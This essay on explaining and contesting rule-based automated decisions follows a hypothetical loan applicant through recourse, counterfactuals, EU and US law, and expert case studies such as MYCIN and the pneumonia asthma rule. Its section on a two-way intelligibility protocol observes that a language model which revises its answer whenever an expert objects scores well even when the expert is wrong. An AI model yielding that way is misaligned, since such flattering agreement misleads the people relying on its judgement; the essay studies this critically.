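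The designs did affect how much evidence people wanted before they said that a theme was present. Those who received recommendations needed less, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who used the AI without getting a recommendation kept about the same standard as people with no AI. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, because accuracy doesn't reveal it. "Bias" may be too strong a word, since people working alone were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and a lower standard isn't necessarily a worse one. But if officers began to uphold refusals on less evidence, people like Ana would be worse off, and the lender's overall accuracy might not change.

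The lender's present rules can't support Miller's approach because they contain only reasons to refuse. An officer looking for reasons to lend to Ana would find none in either trace. The lender could train the system to learn rules for repayment as well, such as "likely to repay if in the same job for five years and never overdrawn". The officer would then see which rules for and against lending apply to Ana and how many past cases support each, but the system would give no verdict.

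This would take more of the officer's attention, and Miller accepts that people may like it less or ignore the evidence. He recommends it for important, infrequent decisions and concedes that plain recommendations may work better for decisions made in bulk. A lender with thousands of applications a week could keep its ordinary traces for most of them and show officers the evidence on both sides when someone like Ana asks for a review.

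## Using an explanation to change an outcome

A loan officer uses a trace to judge a refusal, but Ana wants to reverse hers. She needs a change that she can make, that would alter the decision, and that will still count when she reapplies.

Recourse is a change the affected person can make that would alter the decision. "We would have accepted you if you had lower debts and had never missed a payment" is a true counterfactual explanation, but it gives Ana no recourse because she can't undo the missed payment.

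### What Ana has to change

Suppose the lender sends Ana only her first trace, which lists her low income and high debts. Everything in it is true. She spends a year paying down her debts, applies again, and the lender refuses her under the payment rule. She would have fared no better if she had seen only the second trace and found a guarantor:

| Ana's situation | Income rule | Payment rule | Decision |
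|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Applies | Applies | Refuse |
| Lower debts only | Blocked | Applies | Refuse |
| Guarantor on record only | Applies | Blocked | Refuse |
| Lower debts and guarantor on record | Blocked | Blocked | Accept |

Each change looks useless by itself, so someone who tries them one at a time might give up just before succeeding.

To find everything that would work, write L for low income, H for high debts, M for a missed payment and G for a guarantor on record. The lender refuses Ana if either rule applies, so it accepts her only if both fail. A rule fails when at least one of its conditions is false:

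```
refuse  =  (L and H) or (M and not G)

accept  =  not (L and H)     and  not (M and not G)
        =  (not L or not H)  and  (not M or G)
        =  (not L and not M)  or  (not L and G)
           or  (not H and not M)  or  (not H and G)
```

The last step lists every way to choose one condition from each rule. Two of the four combinations need "not M", and Ana can't undo a missed payment. With M fixed as true, what remains is:

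```
accept  =  G and (not L or not H)
```

Ana therefore needs a guarantor on record and either a higher income or lower debts. Her brother has already signed a guarantee, so a clerk could meet the first requirement by entering it.

The lender could and should tell her this in one sentence, because few applicants would work it out from two traces. Even the capable readers in Lage and colleagues' alien experiments found counterfactual questions much harder than simulation questions.

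### The least costly change

The same problem exists for any model. Let x be the person's case, x′ a changed version of it and f the model:

```
minimise     cost(x, x′)
subject to   f(x′) = accept
             x′ is feasible for this person
```

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) popularized this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted it to help people understand decisions, contest them and alter future ones. Their method searches for a case similar to the person's own but with a different result, and the lender doesn't have to disclose how its model works.

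Closeness alone is a poor guide to action. If we measure it by the number of changed facts, all four of Ana's combinations are equally close, with two changes each, even though two of them would require her to change the past. Those two could still help her contest the decision if the lender had recorded a missed payment by mistake, but they are no use if she really did miss one.

The effort assigned to each change also has to reflect Ana's circumstances. Suppose the lender assumes that raising her income takes 6 units of effort, lowering her debts 3 and recording the guarantee 1. It would recommend lowering her debts and recording the guarantee, for a total of 4, rather than raising her income and recording the guarantee, for a total of 7. But if Ana's employer has just offered her a promotion, raising her income might take almost no effort, and the recommendation would be wrong for her.

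For some people, no feasible change would alter the outcome. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun et al., 2018) proves that everyone has recourse under a linear model if the model gives weight to at least one feature that people can raise or lower without limit, because a large enough change in that feature can outweigh everything else. However, the necessary change could be unrealistic, such as raising one's income to a million euros.

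They also proved that a single unchangeable feature can leave people with no recourse. Suppose applicants need 3 points and can earn one point for each of three things they control, but a past bankruptcy subtracts 1.5 points. Someone who has been bankrupt can reach at most 1.5 points.

Rules make some of these dead ends easy to find. If the lender removed "not guarantor(X)" from its payment rule, the rule would refuse everyone with a missed payment, and an auditor could see that by reading the rule. With a large neural network, the auditor would usually have to search for applicants who could not change their outcome.

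### Searching a set of rules

For a decision tree, a program can find the smallest change quickly. It goes through the leaves labeled "accept", counts how many of the person's facts would have to change to reach each one, and picks the leaf that requires the fewest changes. It can skip any leaf that requires an impossible change.

A rule set that lists reasons for refusal is harder because the program has to block every rule that applies. Ana's two rules have two conditions each, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 combinations of conditions to change. Twenty applicable rules with two conditions each could give 2²⁰, or more than a million. One change may block several rules if they depend on the same fact, so the program has to find the best overlap. It also has to check that a change doesn't trigger a new rule.

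When every rule has two conditions, this includes a well-known hard problem called vertex cover. Each fact can be drawn as a dot and each rule as a line joining its two dots. The program has to pick the fewest dots so that every line touches at least one. No known method is fast for every large network, though ordinary rule sets may be small enough to search completely.

One way to do the search is answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming in which a developer describes what counts as a solution and a general-purpose solver finds it. In *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (2020), Bertossi gives a program that works roughly like this:

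1. Start with the case as recorded.
2. If the model gives it the unwanted result, change one feature to another of its possible values.
3. Repeat until the result changes, then stop.

The solver tries the different choices at step 2, and a further rule counts how many values have changed. Bertossi's *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (2021) applies the method to a sunny day with normal humidity and weak wind. Changing the humidity to high is enough to change the day's classification. Changing the outlook to rain and the wind to strong also works but takes two changes, so the program selects the first answer.

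For Ana, a developer would add a constraint that keeps the missed payment unchanged. The solver would then return the two feasible combinations from the derivation above. A system that shows her only one should at least indicate that there is another.

### When one change causes another

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) object in *Algorithmic Recourse* that a counterfactual explanation shows people which facts would need to be different, but not how to change them. People have to act in the world, and one action may change several facts at once, unlike an edit to a row in a database.

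Suppose another lender accepts people whose annual income plus twice their savings is at least €50,000. Ben earns €31,000 and has €5,000 in savings, which gives him a score of €41,000. The lender tells him that he would have been accepted with an income of €40,000. That is true if his savings stay the same, but they may not:

| Ben's plan | Income | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | €31,000 | €5,000 | €41,000 |
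| Earn €9,000 more, with the same savings | €40,000 | €5,000 | €50,000 |
| Earn €6,000 more and save a quarter of it | €37,000 | €6,500 | €50,000 |
| Spend €2,000 of savings on a course, then earn €9,000 more | €40,000 | €3,000 | €46,000 |

If Ben saves a quarter of any raise, he needs €3,000 less income than the lender advised. If he has to pay for a course to get the raise, he can follow the advice exactly and still be refused.

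Karimi and colleagues therefore propose looking for the least costly action instead of the nearest accepted case. The program has to predict everything that the action would change and then apply the model to the result:

```
minimise     cost(action)
subject to   f(the case after the action and its effects) = accept
```

Using an explanation to change an outcome requires knowledge of cause and effect, which the lender's past decisions may not supply. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (2025) points out that such knowledge isn't always available. Readable rules don't solve this problem. "Refuse people with a low income and high debts" fully specifies when the income rule applies, but not how paying off a debt would affect someone's income or savings.

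Dasgupta (2025), in *Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP*, tries to add the missing knowledge as more rules. His system, CoGS, takes one set of rules for the unwanted decision and another for how facts affect each other. It then searches for a series of steps, as short as possible, to a case that satisfies the causal rules but not the decision rules.

CoGS runs on s(CASP), an ASP system that starts from a question and works backwards through the rules. To find out how Ana could avoid refusal, it would look for a situation in which "not refuse(ana)" is true. It treats the refusal rules as "if and only if", so Ana is not refused exactly when all of them fail.

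In Dasgupta's main example, a bank rejects John because his credit score is 599 or lower. An ordinary counterfactual would have him raise his score, which he can't do directly. CoGS has him clear his debts, after which his score rises to 620 and the bank approves the loan. This is much better advice if clearing debts really raises scores that much.

The results on real datasets are less convincing. For a 28-year-old man in a census dataset, the path to a predicted income above $50,000 includes changing his relationship from "unmarried" to "husband", which changes his marital status to "married". The second change follows correctly from the first, but getting married is absurd advice for raising his income. The published path also raises his capital gain from $6,000 to more than $6,849 but lists no action that would achieve this.

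The other examples are odd too. In a German credit dataset, CoGS shows how someone with a good rating could get a bad one by holding a car or other property instead of real estate. In a used-car dataset, raising a car's maintenance cost from low to medium makes the car acceptable. The program may be following its rules correctly in all these cases, but the changes it suggests are good advice only if those rules are accurate.

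CoGS can learn its causal rules from data, with a user approving them. That approval matters because two facts can go together in the data even when changing one wouldn't change the other. One of Dasgupta's learned rules is that people whose job is "unemployed" also have "unemployed" as their present employment, which is true by definition and doesn't explain how anyone finds work. The "if and only if" reading can also be too strong. If clearing debts were the only way to raise a credit score, John could never improve his by paying bills on time.

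CoGS took about one to three seconds to find each published path, on datasets with only four to seven features. Dasgupta lists CoGS's long computing time as a limitation and plans to speed it up. A lender could wait a few seconds per refusal, but a theory with fifty features might take far longer.

### Whether the change still counts later

Ana may need a year to pay down her debts, and other facts about her will change in the meantime. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) discusses a loan applicant who assumes that her counterfactual explanation will still hold when she is two years older. In a complex model it may not, because the effect of a higher income can depend on age. The paper calls an explanation stable if it still holds after such changes. It also warns that models may not be monotonic, so a person could make a larger change than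 the explanation specified and lose the approval.

Rules can guarantee that meeting a target leads to acceptance. Under the lender's two rules, "lower debts and a guarantor on record" is a sufficient reason for acceptance, so no change in Ana's age, job or anything else can undo it. The lender could give applicants only such targets. It would sometimes have to ask for more than the smallest change that would work, but applicants would know that nothing left out of the explanation could prevent their acceptance once they met the target.

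The guarantee ends when the lender changes its rules. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that research on recourse often assumes the model and the world stay the same. If Ana's lender retrains its rule learner and the new theory uses savings instead of debts, she will have spent a year meeting a condition the lender no longer uses.

No explanation method can prevent this, but the lender can, for instance by promising to accept anyone who makes the stated changes within twelve months and whose situation hasn't otherwise worsened. This would cost the lender money if the old rules turned out to be bad at predicting who repays. Without a promise like this, Ana carries the whole risk of following the lender's advice.

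### What people do with the advice

Researchers have compared several ways of telling people about a refusal. Ana might receive any of these:

| Type of explanation | What Ana might read |
|---|---|
| Reason codes | Low income; high debts; missed payment; no guarantor on record |
| Counterfactual | You would have been accepted with lower debts and a guarantor on record |
| Directive | Ask your branch to record your brother's guarantee, and pay €2,000 off your credit card |

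Reason codes come closest to a rule-based explanation because they list the conditions Ana met, but they leave out how the conditions combine.

Most of the evidence is about what people prefer. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) summarises earlier user studies in which people generally found counterfactual explanations more actionable than lists of important features, especially after a bad result. But counterfactuals that didn't fit a person's needs could be worse than those lists. People also preferred personalised plans to generic ones, and were more satisfied when they could express preferences.

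*Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) more directly tested advice on how to act. Participants played loan officers in fifteen credit scenarios and ranked three explanations by how likely they would be to use each with a customer. The rankings can show which advice a loan officer would prefer to give, but a customer might find the same advice patronising or impossible to follow.

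*An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) presents a tool for rating how much an explanation helps people act. The explanations tested included counterfactual and directive explanations of a model that predicts loan defaults. The paper stresses that the study was meant to evaluate the tool, not the explanations, so lenders shouldn't use its ratings to decide which type to give.

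Researchers usually look for the smallest change because they assume that people favour simpler explanations and are more willing to make smaller changes, as *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes. But Ana might well prefer a large raise that she already expects to a small repayment that she can't afford.

The 2025 paper on time series cites a finding that counterfactuals may offer limited benefit over reason codes when people have relevant attributes that the system doesn't know about. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) reach a similarly sceptical conclusion in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*.

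A plausible reason is that if a counterfactual mentioned only debts and a guarantor, Ana wouldn't realise that income matters, or that her promotion could get her the loan. Reason codes would include income, and she could combine them with what she knows about her own life, but she would still have to guess which changes go together. A sentence that gives both feasible options avoids both problems: "You need a guarantor on record, and either a higher income or lower debts." This wouldn't work with thirty options, and the lender would then have to ask Ana what she could change before choosing which ones to show her.

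Preferences and ratings can't show whether people later get their loans. The lender could find out by randomly giving refused applicants one of the three types of explanation, then recording who reapplies within a year, what they changed and whether they succeed. It should also check whether they repay, because an explanation could help people get approved without reducing the lender's risk, for example if they satisfy the payment rule with a guarantor who has no money.

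### What the law requires

Laws on explanation give an outside standard for whether an explanation is usable, because they apply whether or not a developer considers the model interpretable.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had found that she couldn't afford it. The credit firm Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it gave her even suggested that her credit was very good.

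An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, her value on each factor and the ranges that led to each value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The Court of Justice took a different approach, holding that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. A company must explain even a complicated model. In a case like CK's, the Court added, it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result.

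This is close to a counterfactual explanation. A lender can't satisfy the Court just by printing a trace of forty conditions, even if each one is easy to read. Ana's two short rules would have a much better chance if they were put into ordinary language. Rules that make the decision also fit the words "actually applied" better than a surrogate that is wrong in one case out of ten, although the Court didn't compare the two.

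The ruling doesn't give Ana a right to recourse. According to the Court, the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. "You would have been accepted without the missed payment and with lower debts" shows how different data would have changed the result, so it might meet the Court's standard without helping her get a loan. The GDPR gives her a better remedy for the missing guarantor, because it lets people check the data a company holds about them and have mistakes corrected. She could ask the lender to record her brother's guarantee.

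Trade secrets are especially hard to protect with a short rule model. A bank with a large neural network can give Ana a counterfactual and reveal almost nothing about the network, but her lender can hardly explain both traces without giving away its whole model. The Court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. It also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever that access would expose a trade secret.

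Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR right may miss. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so Article 86 could help Ana even if a loan officer made the final decision. She could ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right has exceptions, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

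Whether Ana could use Article 86 in December 2026 is unclear. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but a month earlier the EU had postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays until 2 December 2027 the rules for classifying systems like the lender's and most duties of the companies that make and use them. Article 86 is in a different chapter and isn't on the list of postponed provisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), published in October, treats it as current law.

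However, the amended Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules begin only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. That condition covers every high-risk system in use today. Read literally, the provision could mean that Ana has no right under Article 86 now, and won't get one in 2028 if the lender keeps its present system. It is also unclear whether learning a new set of rules from new data would count as a significant change in design.

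The wording also leaves room for disagreement about what an explanation must contain. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) criticises existing legal interpretations for neglecting whether people can act on an explanation and whether it matches how the system reached its result. Ana's first trace would match how the system reached its result, but it would not be actionable.

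In the United States, the duty to explain a credit refusal is older and applies whether or not the lender uses AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has to give applicants the specific principal reasons for a refusal. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a circular on how this duty applies to lenders that use complex algorithms. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page.

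The withdrawal removed the agency's guidance but not the duty in the Act. The circular was one of 67 documents that the CFPB withdrew together, and NCLC, a consumer law organisation, notes that the agency didn't question their content. The law firm Mitchell Sandler (*Monthly Fintech 5 Newsletter*, 2025) thinks the circular only restated existing requirements, though the firm expects regulators to be less sceptical of AI in lending. A lender with an opaque model would therefore be unwise to treat the withdrawal as permission to give vague reasons.

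A rule learner makes it easy to produce specific reasons for a decision, but a list of reasons doesn't show which changes would reverse it. Ana's reasons would be her low income, her high debts, her missed payment and the lack of a guarantor on record. She can change all of these except the missed payment. If she has the time and money to change only two, she has three pairs to choose from. She would be refused again if she chose to earn more and owe less, which may seem the most natural pair, because the payment rule would still apply.

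## Cases in which experts worked with rule-based systems

Ana's lender can tell her which conditions led to her refusal, but its rules don't include the reason a missed payment should count against her. Specialists who worked closely with rule-based systems had the same problem. They could easily follow the rules, but they needed knowledge from outside the system to judge whether a rule was right, when to break it and how to repair it.

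### MYCIN and the tetracycline rule

MYCIN, a 1970s medical program with hand-written rules, advised doctors on treating serious infections. According to *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, its builders thought experts would be more likely to accept such a program if it could explain its actions.

When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection, and the doctor typed WHY three times. According to the first answer, knowing this would help determine whether the patient's immune system was suppressed. That in turn would help determine whether the patient had received steroids, which would be evidence that certain bacteria were causing the patient's meningitis.

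Each answer correctly identified the rule in use, but none gave the medical link between steroids and those bacteria. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.

When William Clancey tried to turn MYCIN into a tutor for medical students, he found that much of the reasoning behind its rules was missing. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, gives his best-known example, a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug collects in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN's rules didn't include this. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that he knew what all the words in the rule meant but couldn't understand why it was correct. Wallis and Shortliffe give a second example, a rule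 for combining two antibiotics that omits the reason, that they work better together against a particular infection.

A doctor needs to know the reason for a rule to judge when to break it. The rule against giving children tetracycline exists because the drug can blacken their teeth. That harm is minor compared with an infection that might kill the child, so the doctor may have to prescribe the drug anyway. Someone who has only the rule and its trace can't make that judgement.

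Some conditions in MYCIN's rules could also mislead a reader about the medicine. One rule links alcoholism to particular bacterial causes of meningitis, but applies only to patients over 17 because the rule's writers assumed that children aren't alcoholics. A student could easily take the age condition as medical evidence and conclude that these bacteria don't infect children. The order of MYCIN's questions could mislead students too, since it partly reflected the order in which people had typed in the rules.

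Adding the missing reasons is hard. Clancey found that doctors often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or did so slowly and tentatively. It is also unclear how far an explanation should go, because a full account of the tetracycline rule soon gets into chemical bonding. He concluded that a good explanation connects a rule to something its reader already knows. He described a program that did this for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each one to a step in how infections develop. Readers still had to fill in the other steps from their own medical knowledge.

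When Clancey and his colleagues reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, they needed many hours with the people who had written the rules to work out what its parts were for. A learned rule, such as the lender's payment rule, has no author to consult, and the algorithm that produced it did not use a rationale that could be recovered later.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States tested ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. They wanted hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount what happened when the project tried a rule learner. It produced this rule:

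```
lower_risk(X) ← has_asthma(X)
```

Patients with asthma did die of pneumonia less often than other patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. Without that treatment they would have been at much higher risk, so it would have been dangerous to use the rule to decide who should go home, even though it described past patients accurately. The researchers could not see this from the rule alone. They had to know how dangerous pneumonia is for people with asthma and how hospitals treat them.

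The same thing could easily happen to Ana's lender. Suppose it used to require a large deposit from self-employed borrowers, who then repaid more reliably than other borrowers. A rule learner might produce the rule that self-employed people are safe borrowers. If the lender followed this rule and dropped the deposit, it would remove what had made these borrowers safe.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted factors, scored 0.77. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients. They reasoned that the networks must have learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to correct it, but they could not tell what else might need correcting. For example,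 if doctors had treated pregnant women especially aggressively, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight. The rule learner was thus mainly useful for revealing problems in the data and the other models.

The warning was incomplete. Caruana and colleagues later trained a generalised additive model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. They found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, probably because these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account, reports that the 1990s rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody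 had noticed those patterns.

A hospital that used only the learned rules wouldn't have been misled by chest pain, because the model had no rule about it. But anyone who read the rules to find out what was wrong with the data, or what a neural network might have learned from the same data, would have missed the problem with chest pain. A short rule set shows clearly how one model works, but it shows only part of what is in the data or what other models might learn from it.

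Deleting a bad rule is also not enough to correct the model. Without the asthma rule, a patient's asthma would not affect the prediction, when it should raise the estimated risk. Doctors can't estimate the size of that increase from the data, because so few of these patients went without intensive care. They would have to supply a figure from other research or from their own judgement.

### Which learned rules doctors accept

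The doctors in the pneumonia project had a good reason to reject a surprising rule. Experts also reject rules simply because they look wrong, and sometimes a learner can avoid such rules without losing accuracy.

In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) trained a rule learner called FOCL to detect early dementia. Its data included patients' age, education and answers to standard questions, such as what the date is. Some of the rules it learned made little medical sense. One classified a patient as normal if they had more than five years of education, didn't know the date and couldn't name a nearby street.

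Rules like this can arise by chance. A learner adds conditions to a rule one at a time, and it selects the last ones using only the few patients that remain. Several conditions often fit those patients about equally well, and the learner may select one that no doctor would.

Pazzani and colleagues therefore told FOCL which way each fact should point. A wrong answer could count only as evidence of impairment, for instance, and a right answer only as evidence that the patient was normal. They then asked two neurologists to rate 32 rule lists, half of them learned with these constraints, by how willing they would be to follow each one (from 0 to 10):

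| | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Conditions per list that pointed the wrong way | 2.13 | 0 |
| First neurologist's average rating | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Second neurologist's average rating | 0.25 | 2.38 |

The first neurologist had worked with the project for about a year and knew that it aimed to produce comprehensible rules. The second knew nothing about its aims, which makes the second set of ratings better evidence. Both preferred the constrained rules by a clear margin, and their ratings were more closely related to the number of wrong-way conditions than to rule length. This fits the earlier finding that people don't automatically prefer shorter rules.

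But the second neurologist was still very reluctant to use the constrained rules, understandably. One published list classifies anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, however badly they answer the questions. The list obeys the constraints, because more education is supposed to make dementia less likely, but no doctor would want to send a confused patient home just because they had spent many years in education.

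In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), the same team repeated the comparison with a second medical problem. The constrained rules were again at least as accurate, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

However, making rules agree with experts can hide problems in the data. If the pneumonia researchers had constrained their rule learner so that asthma could only raise the predicted risk of death, it could never have produced the asthma rule. They would have avoided a dangerous rule, but they might also have missed the sign that past treatment had distorted their data. Pazzani and colleagues accept that a surprising condition can lead to new research, and they planned to let the learner break a constraint when it found no good alternative. A lender could run its learner both with and without constraints and ask its officers to explain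 the differences, though the officers might still reject a true rule because it contradicts what they believe.

### Explanations in both directions

So far, people have corrected rules by deleting them or restricting the learner in advance. An expert can also explain to the system why it is wrong. Ute Schmid and Bettina Finzel proposed a way to do this for medical diagnosis in 2020 and called it "mutual explanations". They extended the ILP system Aleph so that a doctor can ask for an explanation in words and correct the diagnosis, the explanation or both. The corrections limit which rules Aleph can learn next.

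Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera (2022), in *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message*, argue for this kind of exchange in general. They think people and machines will have to trade information over several rounds when neither has the complete answer. Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, turned the idea into a protocol. Each side sends a prediction with an explanation, and the other side labels its reply according to how far it agrees:

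| Agrees with | Reply |
|---|---|
| Both the prediction and the explanation | Ratify |
| Only one of them | Revise, if it can improve its own model; otherwise refute |
| Neither | Reject |

One example comes from a system for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Neural networks estimated the probability of various features in each image, and a decision tree used those estimates to reach a diagnosis. For one patient the diagnosis was "not Covid", and the explanation listed five conditions from the tree, including a low probability of air-space opacification (cloudy areas in the lungs). A senior radiologist objected that the explanation left out a cloudy area in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid. In the protocol's terms, the radiologist refuted the explanation.

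The real exchange ended there, because the system had no way to use the reply. A system that could use it would learn from the radiologist's correction and send a revised diagnosis with new reasons. If the radiologist agreed with both, they would reply "ratify" and the exchange would end. Otherwise, there could be another round.

The mistake more likely came from the network that missed the cloudy area than from the tree, which may have worked as designed. Correcting only the tree's rules might therefore not have helped. A useful protocol would also let the radiologist specify which part of the system was wrong.

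The radiologist reviewed 30 images. Baskar and colleagues classify the responses as 17 ratifications, 11 refutations and two rejections. The system's diagnosis was right in 21 cases, but in four of those the radiologist found the explanation incomplete or incorrect, which checking the diagnoses alone would not have revealed.

Baskar and colleagues also use the labels to define a machine's messages as "intelligible" to a person if the person ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects. By this definition, only the 17 ratified explanations were intelligible to the radiologist. But the radiologist could hardly have pointed out the missing cloudy area without understanding the explanation, so the definition can't be right as an account of understanding. The 2022 paper had treated a refutation as evidence of understanding. Baskar and colleagues changed this because the label alone doesn't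 show whether the person understood the explanation and disagreed or didn't understand it. Ratification has the same weakness, since people can agree with explanations they haven't understood.

Information can also help when it goes only from people to the machine. Baskar and colleagues cite drug-design experiments in which researchers put chemists' knowledge, such as definitions of ring structures, into logical form and gave it to neural networks. One type of network performed better on 71 of 73 datasets and another on 63, but the chemists still couldn't understand the resulting models.

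### The protocol with a language model

In *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (2024), Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues tried the protocol with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of a rule learner. The model diagnosed X-rays and proposed ways to synthesise drug molecules. Chemists took part in the drug tests, but a database of radiologists' reports took the place of the person in the X-ray test. A program passed the messages through a shared database, as the survey *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes, and this leaves a record of who changed their answer and when.

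Each test had 20 sessions, and the table shows how many met each description:

| | X-ray database | Chemist on the research team | First outside test chemist | Second outside test chemist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side's messages intelligible to the other | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Model never refuted or rejected, and revised at least once | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Person never refuted or rejected, and revised at least once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

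The protocol makes strong results like those in the first row fairly easy to achieve. Neither side could reject anything in the early messages of a session, so a complete disagreement at that stage counted as a refutation or revision. In eight of the sessions with the chemist from the research team, the two sides agreed within three messages. In another seven, they agreed after some refutations and revisions, which is a more interesting result.

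The other rows suggest that the model did most of the adapting. Unlike the database, the chemists could have made revisions. There was no session in which a chemist learned from the model without also refuting it. A model that revises its output whenever an expert objects will score well on this measure even when the expert is wrong.

Mestha and colleagues found a related problem in the tests with the two chemists, where the model's revisions didn't always improve its performance. These tests lacked a check used in the X-ray test, where the model could revise its answer only if this improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases. The lender would need a similar check before it adopted any rule that an officer proposed.

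### Reviewing decisions in a fixed order

An expert can correct a fault only after finding it. A team at Oregon State University tested whether following a fixed procedure makes faults easier to find. The team's AI, which wasn't a rule learner, learned to play a strategy game by trial and error and chose each move by searching a tree of possible futures.

That tree was a complete and accurate record of how the AI chose a move, much like a trace, but it was too large for people to take in. In *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe their attempts to make such records useful. In an early experiment with a simpler game, 124 people saw different kinds of explanation, or none. No kind was best overall, and how well people predicted the AI's next move varied greatly from one decision to another. The team came to suspect that people were spending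 much of their effort working out how to use the explanations.

They therefore adapted the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s. A facilitator first explains the setting and what the AI is trying to achieve. For each decision, the reviewer considers what should happen, watches what happens, explains why and writes down what they learned. At the end, the reviewer draws lessons from all the decisions together.

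The team then asked people who knew strategy games, but had no background in AI, to find flaws in the AI's reasoning. Everyone had the same explanations, and some also followed the review procedure. Those who followed it found significantly more of the real flaws, and a significantly larger share of the flaws they reported were real. Dodge and colleagues think having to predict the AI's move before seeing it helped, though they didn't test that step separately.

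The procedure would probably suit a rule learner too, since it has people form their own view before they see the advice, as suggested earlier for the officers at Ana's lender. Clancey had a similar idea when he looked back on MYCIN. He wrote that he should have challenged medical students to defeat the program by finding new cases where it failed and explaining why.

### How far these cases generalise

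These cases involve very few experts, including two neurologists, one radiologist and three chemists. They do show what can happen. The tetracycline rule, for instance, proves that a fully traceable rule can lack the reason a doctor needs. But nobody can estimate from these cases how often experts catch a bad rule.

The asthma rule is especially likely to give too favourable an impression, because it became famous as a result of people noticing it in time. If doctors somewhere approved a harmful rule because it sounded sensible, the mistake may never have been reported, since nobody would have known to look for it. The patterns about chest pain and heart disease came to light only because researchers returned to the same data two decades later with a different kind of model.

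Medicine may also be an unusually good setting for this kind of checking, because doctors know a lot about how diseases work and can often tell when a rule has cause and effect wrong. Loan officers have no comparable science of why people default. They might recognise a rule that merely reflects an old deposit policy, but they would find it harder to judge a rule about how often applicants change their phone number, for example.

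Reports from people who use rule learners daily would best fill this gap, but detailed ones seem scarce, even from 2025 and 2026. Ana's lender could produce one with little effort. Whenever an officer overruled the system, she would record the rule, her reason and any fact the system lacked. After a year or two, the lender could compare repayments on the loans officers had granted against the rules with repayments on its other loans.
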